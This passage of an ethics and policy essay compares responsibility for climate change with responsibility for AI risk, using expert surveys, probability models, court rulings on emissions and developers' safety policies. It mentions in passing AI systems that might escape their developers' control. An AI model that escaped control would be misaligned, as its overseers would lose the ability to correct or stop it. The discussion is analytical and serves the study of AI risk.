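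### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks. They scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on both vulnerability to the risk and responsibility for addressing it.

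The scores for vulnerability and responsibility were almost opposites. AI users and the wider public had median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, but members of the public who are merely affected by AI scored 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and 3 to 4 for vulnerability. The study describes vulnerability as diffuse and responsibility as concentrated in developers and governance bodies. One expert warned that giving responsibility to the public "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

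Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data had the lowest vulnerability scores, typically 2, and experts assigned them comparatively little responsibility. This is surprising because a few companies own most of the chips, and a supplier could put pressure on several developers at once. Part of the explanation may be that the category combined owners of data centres with suppliers of data, who have much less power over developers.

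The experts volunteered or accepted invitations, and 79% came from Europe or North America, so people who already worried about AI may be overrepresented. An expert who gave developers a high score did not necessarily think that any single developer could change the outcome.

### Risks that add up

Hormio notes that because emissions add up, a state that cuts its own reduces the eventual harm, or the risk of it, whatever other states do. But even a very large emitter such as the United States could not come close to solving the problem alone. The world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. Including deforestation, it emits 43.3 billion tonnes a year, which would use up that budget in about three and a half years. If the United States stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow and nobody else changed, the budget would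 last about five months longer. The American cuts would keep reducing harm after that, because 1.6 °C of warming is less harmful than 1.7 °C.

### Risks that need only one failure

A disaster from advanced AI might need only one developer, for instance a company that releases a system it cannot control. Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing such a disaster over some period. The chance that one developer avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

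1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

As an invented example, if five developers each independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. With four developers it is 7.8%, so one developer's departure removes 1.8 percentage points, almost a fifth of the risk. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, that departure reduces expected deaths by nearly 150 million.

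The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody replaces the developer that leaves. Both assumptions are doubtful. Developers use similar methods, so they may share the same undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, the risk is 2% whether there are five developers or four. Competition also links their risks. If the remaining four felt less pressure and became more careful, lowering their risk to 1.5% each, the total would fall to 5.9%. But if they hurried to win the departed developer's customers and raised their risk to 2.5% each, the total would return to 9.6%.

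The result also depends on which developer leaves and how dangerous the others are:

| Invented case | Risk with five developers | Risk after one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All at 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| One at 10%, four at 1%; a careful one leaves | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| One at 10%, four at 1%; the reckless one leaves | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| All at 80% | 99.97% | 99.84% |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage no matter who emits it, but in the second and third rows one reckless company creates most of the danger. Persuading that company to be as careful as the others would reduce the total risk to 4.9%, nearly as much of a reduction as closing it would achieve. A policy that improved the average developer's safety without reaching the worst developer could easily fail.

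In the last row, a developer could truthfully say that leaving would change almost nothing. That excuse holds only if the other developers are extremely dangerous, and believing that is hard to reconcile with competing against them to go faster.

### Five actors compared with billions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with the assumption that one agent's conduct leaves the level of risk basically unchanged. That assumption is much weaker for five actors than for billions. If eight billion people shared the same 9.6% risk equally, one person dropping out would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 88 billion. If five developers shared it equally, one dropping out would lower the probability by about 1 in 54. A reduction of that size plainly matters, whereas philosophers argue at length about whether a Sunday drive makes any difference at all.

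However, no developer can remove the risk alone. If one company made its own systems perfectly safe, the other four would still pose a combined risk of 7.8%. Because any single developer could cause a disaster, the case for joint rules remains strong even when there are very few actors.

Backward-looking responsibility would be easier to assign for a disaster caused by one company's AI system than for climate change, because that company could have prevented the disaster by not releasing the system. This is true even if competition led it to take the risk. Its rivals may share some blame for the competitive pressure, but responsibility would not be spread evenly among the companies as responsibility for warming is spread among emitters.

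If a single company controlled the most capable AI, the risk calculated with the formula would fall, since one developer at 2% is safer than five, but the risk from concentrated power would rise. The experts in the Delphi study gave an 18% chance that AI would concentrate power with catastrophic results within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They defined catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

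### Risks that depend on millions of adopters

Some structural risks arise more from how millions of people and firms use AI than from a few releases. Job loss is the clearest example. If 500,000 firms each use AI to replace ten employees, together they eliminate five million jobs. A firm that refuses saves only ten of those jobs and may lose business to cheaper rivals. As with emissions, the effects mostly add up, and no adopter has much influence on the total.

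The gradual loss of human influence could work similarly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discusses the argument that economies and governments share power with ordinary people partly because they need people's work, thinking and consent. As AI supplies more of these, strikes and boycotts may lose their force. A town council that uses AI to draft its budget has not taken power away from anyone, but if nearly every council, employer and ministry stops needing people, citizens may have little left to bargain with.

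The Delphi results suggest that such risks are harder to reduce than those from a race between developers. The experts thought that with practical, cost-effective measures, the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers and states could fall from about 17% to 7%. Even with such measures, they put it at 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 11% for concentration of power. The study argues that safety teams at AI companies cannot fix these problems, which call for competition policy and protection for workers.

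Still, millions of adopters buy from a few suppliers, much as millions of drivers buy from a few dozen oil companies. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users. Developers like OpenAI that run their models on their own or rented servers can also restrict what the models do for every customer at once, whereas an oil company cannot recall a barrel it has sold. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control because it cannot take back the copies.

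## Does it excuse a company that someone else would do the same?

A frontier developer is too large to call its contribution negligible. Its defenders more often say that if it stopped, a rival would build the same system. This is the substitution argument: abstaining is pointless because someone else would do the same thing. In its strict form it has three steps:

1. If this company abstains, another will do the same thing, on the same scale and at about the same time.
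2. The harm will therefore be just as great.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the harm greater than it would otherwise have been.

It would follow that the company does nothing wrong by going ahead. Unlike the excuse for the Sunday drive, this argument does not depend on the contributor being small. Even the largest oil company in the world could use it if rivals were ready to replace everything it sold.

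Companies often mix this no-difference claim with two others. The no-difference claim fails if rivals would replace only part of what the company does. The displacement claim is that a careful company reduces harm by taking part, because it keeps a careless one out. This fails if the company is no safer than the one that would replace it. The reciprocity claim is that a company owes restraint only if its rivals also hold back. This claim is about fairness, so it could hold even if one company's restraint would do a lot of good. A company can't consistently say both that its participation changes nothing and that it makes the world safer.

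### How courts have treated the excuse

The Dutch government tried a related excuse when Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued it for cutting emissions too slowly. The Netherlands emits less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, but in December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It reasoned that every reduction leaves more of the world's carbon budget unused, and that any country could escape its duty if courts accepted its small share or the failings of others as an excuse. This reasoning is a good answer to the reciprocity claim, but it is less useful against a company that sells fuel, because the company's customers may buy elsewhere.

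An Australian court addressed that problem in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales and argued that the emissions would occur whether or not the mine was built, because buyers would find other coal. Environmental Law Australia calls this the "drug dealers defence". Chief Judge Preston rejected the argument and refused the mine, though mainly for reasons other than climate. According to the legal site Mondaq, he found a "logical flaw" in the argument and noted that American courts had rejected it too. He reasoned that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other mine might also cause it.

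Someone who accepts step 3 will reply that the impact is unacceptable only if it adds to the total. Preston's contrast between a definite mine and a hypothetical one is harder to dismiss, because if there is a 70% chance that another mine would replace this one in full, approving it still adds 30% of its emissions on average. Other judges have been more receptive to the substitution argument. According to *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW* (Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy, 2023), Queensland's Land Court had until recently repeatedly accepted it when approving coal mines.

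The fullest treatment of this question comes from a case that Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, brought against Shell. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, mainly because scientists do not agree on a percentage for any single company. It also found that the order might achieve nothing.

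About two-thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reports come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could have obeyed the order by giving up some of this trade, but another middleman would then have sold the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 affected the spot market for oil for only a few months.

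Milieudefensie's experts cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences for new extraction. For every 100 barrels left in the ground, the world would burn 20 to 60 fewer, so other producers would replace 40 to 80. The judges accepted that a limit on production might cut emissions, but replied that the research concerned a whole country's production, and that the market absorbs a limit on one company's sales more easily.

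The judges therefore accepted the substitution argument only for resale, and only as a reason not to grant a particular order. Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in the order they request, and they have none if it would not reduce emissions. The judges still held that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions and that one can expect more of it than of most companies. They rejected Shell's claim that it has no influence over what customers burn. They also thought that its planned investment in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, though they did not have to decide that.

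Milieudefensie has appealed. At the Supreme Court hearing in May 2026, its lawyers replied that new fields create demand as well as meeting it (Fruytier and Cox, *Notes of the Oral Arguments*, 2026). Drilling platforms and pipelines take decades to pay for themselves, so their owners have a reason to keep selling fuel cheaply and to resist laws that would stop them. The lawyers added that a collective problem could never be solved if each party were excused until the others acted. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has also filed another case, against Shell's plans to produce more gas (NL Times, *New lawsuit against Shell*, 2026). An order limiting production would avoid much of the appeal court's objection.

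Two other rulings in 2026 make it harder for producers to treat emissions from burning their fuel as only the customer's responsibility. In June a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). On 13 November the Supreme Court of Norway struck down the approvals of three North Sea developments because the government had not assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas (*Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig*, 2026). By six votes to five, the judges also required the government to consider each project together with the others already approved on the Norwegian shelf, which prevents it from making each field's emissions look negligible by assessing them alone. However, the government's mistake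 was procedural, so the ruling does not establish that opening the fields would be wrong.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI developers have written versions of the argument into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for the company's most capable models. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower them if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

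Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. But from October 2024, a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The same newsletter reports that Dario Amodei, who leads the company, prefers Anthropic models, even less safe ones, to unsafe models controlled by authoritarian governments. This is the displacement claim, and Anthropic has relied on it for years. In a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, the company calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on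 safety at the frontier.

OpenAI's clause is most reasonable for misuse. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone build a weapon, a terrorist will use that model, so safeguards on OpenAI's would prevent little. The reasoning does not apply to systems that might escape their developers' control, because each of those adds a danger of its own. Suppose two careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing such a disaster and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 6.9%. If the careful two relax until each has a 4% chance, they are still safer than their rival, but the total rises to 12.4%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but whether it does depends largely on how honestly a company under commercial pressure judges its own effect on the total.

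The reciprocity claim looks weaker when the risk falls on outsiders. It is unfair for one company to pay alone for a street light that all its neighbours use. But a driver who speeds past a school cannot defend himself by saying that other drivers were speeding too, because the children never agreed that other drivers' behaviour should determine how much protection they get. Rivals' conduct can still affect how much we may ask a company to sacrifice, especially if a pause would bankrupt it.

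Conditional promises can also help, depending on the condition. A developer that offers to stop if its rivals verifiably stop gives them a reason to agree, which matters if distrust is what prevents an agreement. But if a developer reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company gains some influence over everyone else's standards.

Governments use the reciprocity claim too. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, observed that no major jurisdiction had banned the most dangerous kinds of AI research, partly because they feared it would move elsewhere. Companies then cite the lack of regulation as a reason to continue. Fruytier and Cox describe the same pattern in the oil industry. They report that Shell says governments should regulate the whole system, while it spends about €50 million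 a year on lobbying. If a company helps keep the rules weak, it cannot fairly use them as an excuse for its own conduct.

### The statement against Anthropic

Critics brought a similar charge against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before it first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, criticises Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI while warning that people could lose control of it, or that a few could use it to gain too much power. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cite the decision to drop the commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to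 *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity is that people are accountable for the joint projects they take part in, whether or not their own part makes a difference, and Bill McKibben, who co-founded the climate campaign 350.org. They also include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so signing is not evidence that they agree about the danger.

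The statement does not directly answer the substitution argument, since Anthropic could accept that it is racing and still maintain that the race would be more dangerous without it. But the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges bears directly on the displacement claim, because a company that gives up precautions to keep pace is less of an improvement on the rivals it displaces. The statement acknowledges that those rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one, which is a complaint about honesty as much as about risk.

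### How complete is the replacement?

Suppose a developer adds *R* percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it left, rivals would take over a share *r* of its work, and they would be *m* times as dangerous in doing it. Leaving out any further effects, its departure reduces the total risk by about:

*R* × (1 − *r* × *m*)

If the developer adds 2 points, for example:

| Share of its work that rivals take over | Their danger, compared with its own | Effect of its leaving on total risk |
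|---|---|---|
| 100% | The same | No change |
| 60% | The same | Falls by 0.8 points |
| 60% | 1.5 times | Falls by 0.2 points |
| 60% | Twice | Rises by 0.4 points |
| 100% | 1.5 times | Rises by 1 point |

The no-difference claim is correct only in the first row, or where the two factors cancel out. Taking part reduces the risk only if *m* is greater than 1 ÷ *r*. If replacement in AI were as incomplete as in the research on American oil, at 40 to 80%, rivals would have to be more than 2.5 times as dangerous as the company at the low end of that range, and more than 1.25 times at the high end, for its taking part to reduce the risk.

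Nobody has measured *r* for AI, and it probably varies with what a company does. A firm that repackages another developer's model is like Enron, and its customers could find a substitute within weeks. A developer that discovers how to make models more capable is closer to an oil producer, because its rivals cannot resell a capability that nobody has worked out how to build. A developer is also easy to replace as a renter of chips, which are scarce enough that others would quickly take any it gave up. Some of those chips would go to rival developers, and some to advertising or biology, where they would add much less to the risk.

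Rivals seem to differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that publish their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Even if the grades are fair, the differences may not last. The index also reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Military work need not be reckless, but the change suggests that companies can move towards their competitors' more permissive policies.

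The displacement claim also fails unless taking part deprives a rival of something, such as customers, chips, researchers or the lead. Otherwise, the world faces the risk from both the careful company and the careless one.

### Delay and the pace of the race

Even if another company would do all the same work, it would usually do it later. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops, the next one reaches the same point three months later. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and three more months of safety research would lower that to 9.9%. The delay would then save about 8 million lives on average.

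Delay also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI medicine would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting three months would mean about 1.5 million more deaths. The delay is also much less valuable if the company that stopped was doing most of the safety research, and it could be harmful if the next developer were far more reckless. Still, a company does not show that stopping is pointless by saying that a rival would "only" be a few months behind.

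A developer may also speed up its rivals. It shows them what is possible and attracts investment to the whole industry, and rivals may cut their own testing to keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. If a developer's presence adds half a point to the risk from its rivals, then in the fourth row of the table, where rivals are twice as dangerous, its departure would reduce the total risk by 0.1 points instead of raising it by 0.4.

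The industry's history gives some support to this worry. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they feared what Google might do with very capable AI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly to put more weight on safety. Each company began as a more careful alternative and became another competitor. Google might have moved just as fast without them, though the release of ChatGPT plainly made it hurry.

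### If the outcome really would be the same

Suppose two companies will each release the same unsafe system if the other does not. One releases it and people die. It can truthfully say that they would have died anyway. The other company could have said the same if it had gone first. If this excuses whichever company acts, nobody is to blame for deaths that either company would knowingly have risked causing. Step 3 of the substitution argument must therefore be wrong, at least as a test for blame.

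A defender of step 3 could answer that the two companies did wrong together, since the victims would have lived if both had held back. This view is reasonable, but it still leaves each company with duties. A company that knows joint restraint would work ought to propose it, support laws that would require it, and avoid misleading the public about the danger. A company that did none of these things would have little basis for claiming that it had no alternative.

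The fact that someone else would have done the same is an even weaker reason to refuse compensation. A burglar has to return a stolen television even if another burglar was about to take it. Similarly, a developer whose system injures people owes them compensation even if a competitor's system would have injured them a month later.

### When the argument works, and when it fails

The argument is most persuasive when the people at risk would want the company to carry on. Suppose that a reckless rival is certain to build the technology, that the careful company can draw customers and researchers away from the rival, and that the careful company's safety research protects everyone. Even if nobody ought to be building the technology, a pause by the careful company would then satisfy its conscience but put the public at greater risk.

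Opponents can accept that reasoning but doubt that any company is in a position to apply it. Every developer tends to think itself more careful than the others, and each has billions of dollars at stake in the answer. If five developers all join a race to keep out somebody worse, most of them must be mistaken about who is worst, and together they create the danger that each one cites. The people at risk also haven't agreed to let the companies decide.

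The dispute therefore depends largely on evidence that companies could provide. A developer that says rivals would take its place if it stopped could publish its estimate of how far behind they are and say what would make it stop. It could also let outsiders check whether it is still safer than those rivals. Without such evidence, the public has little reason to accept the excuse, since a reckless company would offer the same one.

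### "Someone else would take my job"

Employees can make the same argument, often with more justification, because a frontier developer can usually fill a vacancy. In the earlier example of a team of 3,000, losing an average researcher for a year delayed progress by about three hours. If the post stays empty for two months and the successor is 10% less productive for the other ten, the company loses three months of work instead of twelve, and the delay shrinks to about 45 minutes.

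But if the company fills the post with a researcher from a rival developer, the resignation still leaves the industry one person short until somebody new enters it. The few people whose ideas their colleagues depend on are also harder to replace. For safety staff, though, resigning may be counterproductive, because a company that loses its most worried employees may replace them with people who object less.

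When someone resigns in protest, their warning remains even if a successor does the same work. In the Shell case, the appeal judges considered the signal that an order might send to other investors too speculative to count as a legal interest. But a person deciding whether to resign can give some weight to a small chance of influencing others, as a voter does.

The fact that someone else would do a job equally well may justify staying in it, especially for an employee with a family to support, but it does not justify everything the job might involve. An engineer who hides a dangerous test result is responsible for hiding it, even if a colleague would have done the same.

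## Can the harm be measured and traced to those who contributed?

Contributors can be made to pay for a harm in proportion to their part in it only if someone can measure each part and connect it to the damage. Climate scientists can now do this for a single oil company, with wide margins of error, but nobody can yet do it for an AI developer.

### Why a tonne of carbon dioxide is so useful

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect whoever emits it. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. If a company produced 2% of that total, we can therefore infer, without running a climate model, that it caused roughly 2% of the warming from carbon dioxide.

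The rule is only approximate, though counting tonnes alone still gives close to the right answer. Fossil fuel companies also release methane, which scientists must convert into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Oceans and forests absorb carbon over time, so two companies with the same total may have left different amounts in the air. Timing also affects the damage. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) traces 17% more carbon dioxide since 1920 to Saudi Aramco than to Chevron, but only 4% more economic loss from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, probably because more of Saudi Aramco's emissions came late in the period.

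### From an oil company to lost income

To win damages, a claimant usually has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Callahan and Mankin apply this test by simulating the world with and without one company's emissions, in three steps:

1. A simple climate model calculates global temperature from all human emissions, then again without the company's carbon dioxide and methane. They repeat this about a thousand times with different assumptions. On average, Chevron accounts for 0.025 °C of the warming in 2020, which was more than 1 °C in total.
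2. They use 80 simulations from more detailed models to work out how global warming changes the five hottest days of the year in each region. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036 °C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.
3. They convert the extra heat into lost income, using past data on heat and economic growth. If the five hottest days are 1 °C hotter, a tropical region loses more than one percentage point of growth that year, while temperate regions lose little. They assume that economies recover within two or three years.

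The estimated global loss from Chevron's emissions is $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies in the study, it is $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The worst losses are in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, far from most of the companies' headquarters. Estimates for single events are less certain. Chevron's emissions probably cost Russia $2.8 billion in the 2010 heatwave, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

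Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant, so in their simulated world without Chevron, nobody else sells the oil. Their figure is therefore the damage done by Chevron's emissions, which is larger than the damage the world would have avoided if Chevron had never existed. If rivals had replaced 40 to 80% of Chevron's oil, as in the research on American oil cited against Shell, the avoided damage would be about $0.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Callahan and Mankin's original figure may still be the right one for compensation, which a company can owe even if it was replaceable.

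Some choices in the calculation are moral or legal, such as when to start counting. A company responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion of heat losses if the count starts in 1850. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists first made a successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, by which time scientists broadly agreed about the problem. The later dates fit the view that a company is to blame only for harm it could have foreseen. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice to courts. They also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels because, they argue, customers have already paid the companies for them.

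Quilcaille and colleagues traced heatwaves to individual emitters but did not estimate the financial damage. They examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and found that climate change had made every one hotter and more likely. They then estimated the contributions of 180 carbon majors, which together caused about half of the 1.3 °C of warming by 2023. Even the smallest, the coal producer Elgaugol, emitted enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Saudi Aramco's emissions did the same for 51 heatwaves, according to Carbon Brief, although they made the heatwaves only 0.04 °C hotter on average.

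These multiples are so large because the heatwaves would have been almost impossible in a cooler world. A tiny probability can still be small after it is multiplied by 10,000. The multiples are also very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare, according to Scientific American. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that climate change as a whole made 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, with a 95% range of 7 to 158 heatwaves.

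When probability rises this steeply, it is difficult to divide the increase among emitters. Suppose that a heatwave has a 0.1% chance of happening without warming, a 1% chance if one of two equal companies emits, and a 10% chance if both do. Removing one company's emissions when both emit lowers the chance by 9 percentage points. Attributing 9 points to each company gives a total of 18, although the chance rose by only 9.9. Adding one company's emissions when neither emits raises the chance by just 0.9 points, which gives a total of only 1.8. Quilcaille and colleagues calculate both figures for each company and take the average, a sensible convention that physics does not require. In this example, the average is 4.95 points per company, which adds up to exactly 9.9.

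### A Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that is growing as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, to make it help pay for flood protection. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that RWE had produced about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked for the same share of the cost, roughly €17,000.

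The first court, in Essen, rejected the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions, and that nobody could trace one person's loss to one company's emissions because all emissions mix together. This resembles the inefficacy argument about the Sunday drive, applied to one of Europe's largest emitters.

In May 2025 the appeal court in Hamm also ruled against Lliuya but rejected most of that reasoning. RWE had argued that its contribution was a drop in the ocean. The judges compared it with other emitters' contributions and found it substantial, since no single emitter accounts for more than 3.6% of global emissions, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025). To show that their reasoning would not expose every motorist to a lawsuit, the judges put an average German's share at 0.0000000628%,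 about six million times smaller than RWE's.

The test identifies large contributors well, but it does not show whether a contribution makes a difference. If a billion equal emitters had caused all the warming, no single contribution would stand out and perhaps nobody would be liable. The test would easily pick out frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

The court also held that RWE could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal would warm the planet, and that its government permits did not oblige a Peruvian homeowner to put up with the damage. Lliuya lost because court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1%. His side wanted to multiply this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the judges said the result would still be below 5%, which was too low.

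The ruling supports climate liability less strongly than some headlines suggested. The claim failed before the judges had to test the attribution science. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that their acceptance of liability was a side remark and binds nobody. Courts in Munich and Stuttgart had earlier dismissed climate claims because the companies had broken no law, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that May that no climate lawsuit anywhere had led to liability damages.

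### What would the AI equivalent of a tonne be?

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, most resembles a tonne of carbon dioxide because it can be counted and added up. But what a given amount of compute can do changes quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, the method combines the growth in models' capabilities with data on their training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^24 in 2026, or one thirty-sixth as many. The equivalent for carbon dioxide would be a tonne emitted in 2026 doing 36 times as much damage as one emitted in 2024.

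Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers outside those clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more. Compute therefore still gives some indication of who is at the frontier, but it is a poor measure of how much each developer adds to the risk.

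Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company set limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in capability.

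Tests of finished models have a different weakness. They become too easy as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023 and has since levelled off. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, instead estimate how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. This length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The researchers also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to create, and computers can't check the results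 of many kinds of valuable work.

Even a perfect capability test would not produce scores that can be added together like tonnes of emissions. Nine models that can each complete a three-hour task are not equivalent to one that can complete a 27-hour task. Capability also does not show how careful a developer is. A developer with excellent safeguards may pose less risk than a rival with a weaker model and no safeguards.

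Outsiders also have less evidence about AI developers than about oil companies. The Carbon Majors database draws on public records such as companies' regulatory filings, whereas much of the best information about AI stays inside the developers. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing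 power. If rivals published the same figures and outsiders checked them, the public could compare developers' conduct, but still could not add up their contributions to any harm.

A developer's revenue and number of users are easier to find out. The number of users is a reasonable guide to risks that spread through adoption, such as job loss. It is a poor guide to loss of control, because a model tested only inside a company has no customers and could still escape. Revenue mainly shows who profits and who can afford to pay. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn almost nothing from a dangerous release.

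| Measure | Is a unit equally risky whoever contributes it? | Do the units add up? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, algorithms differ and keep improving | Yes | Finding likely frontier developers |
| Measured capability | No, safeguards differ | No | Judging how dangerous one model could be |
| Users | No, uses differ | Yes, apart from people who use several products | Job loss and dependence on AI |
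| Revenue | No, prices and products differ | Yes | Deciding who can pay |

The lack of a common unit would also cause trouble in court. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman who blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Nobody could tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their share of the market. That was defensible because the companies' pills were essentially identical. AI models differ from one another, so a careful developer could fairly object to paying by market share for a danger that a reckless one had created.

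### Paying for a disaster before it happens

Attribution science can only explain damage that has already happened. Callahan and Mankin could compare a simulated world with thirty years of recorded temperatures and incomes. Before an AI catastrophe happens, only its probability can be divided among contributors, and experts disagree widely about how large that probability is. After the worst kind of catastrophe, there might be no courts left to apportion the harm.

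Waiting until after a disaster to assign responsibility could also be unfair. Suppose five developers each take a 2% risk of causing a disaster, and one is unlucky and causes one. The other four put people's lives at the same risk but might pay nothing.

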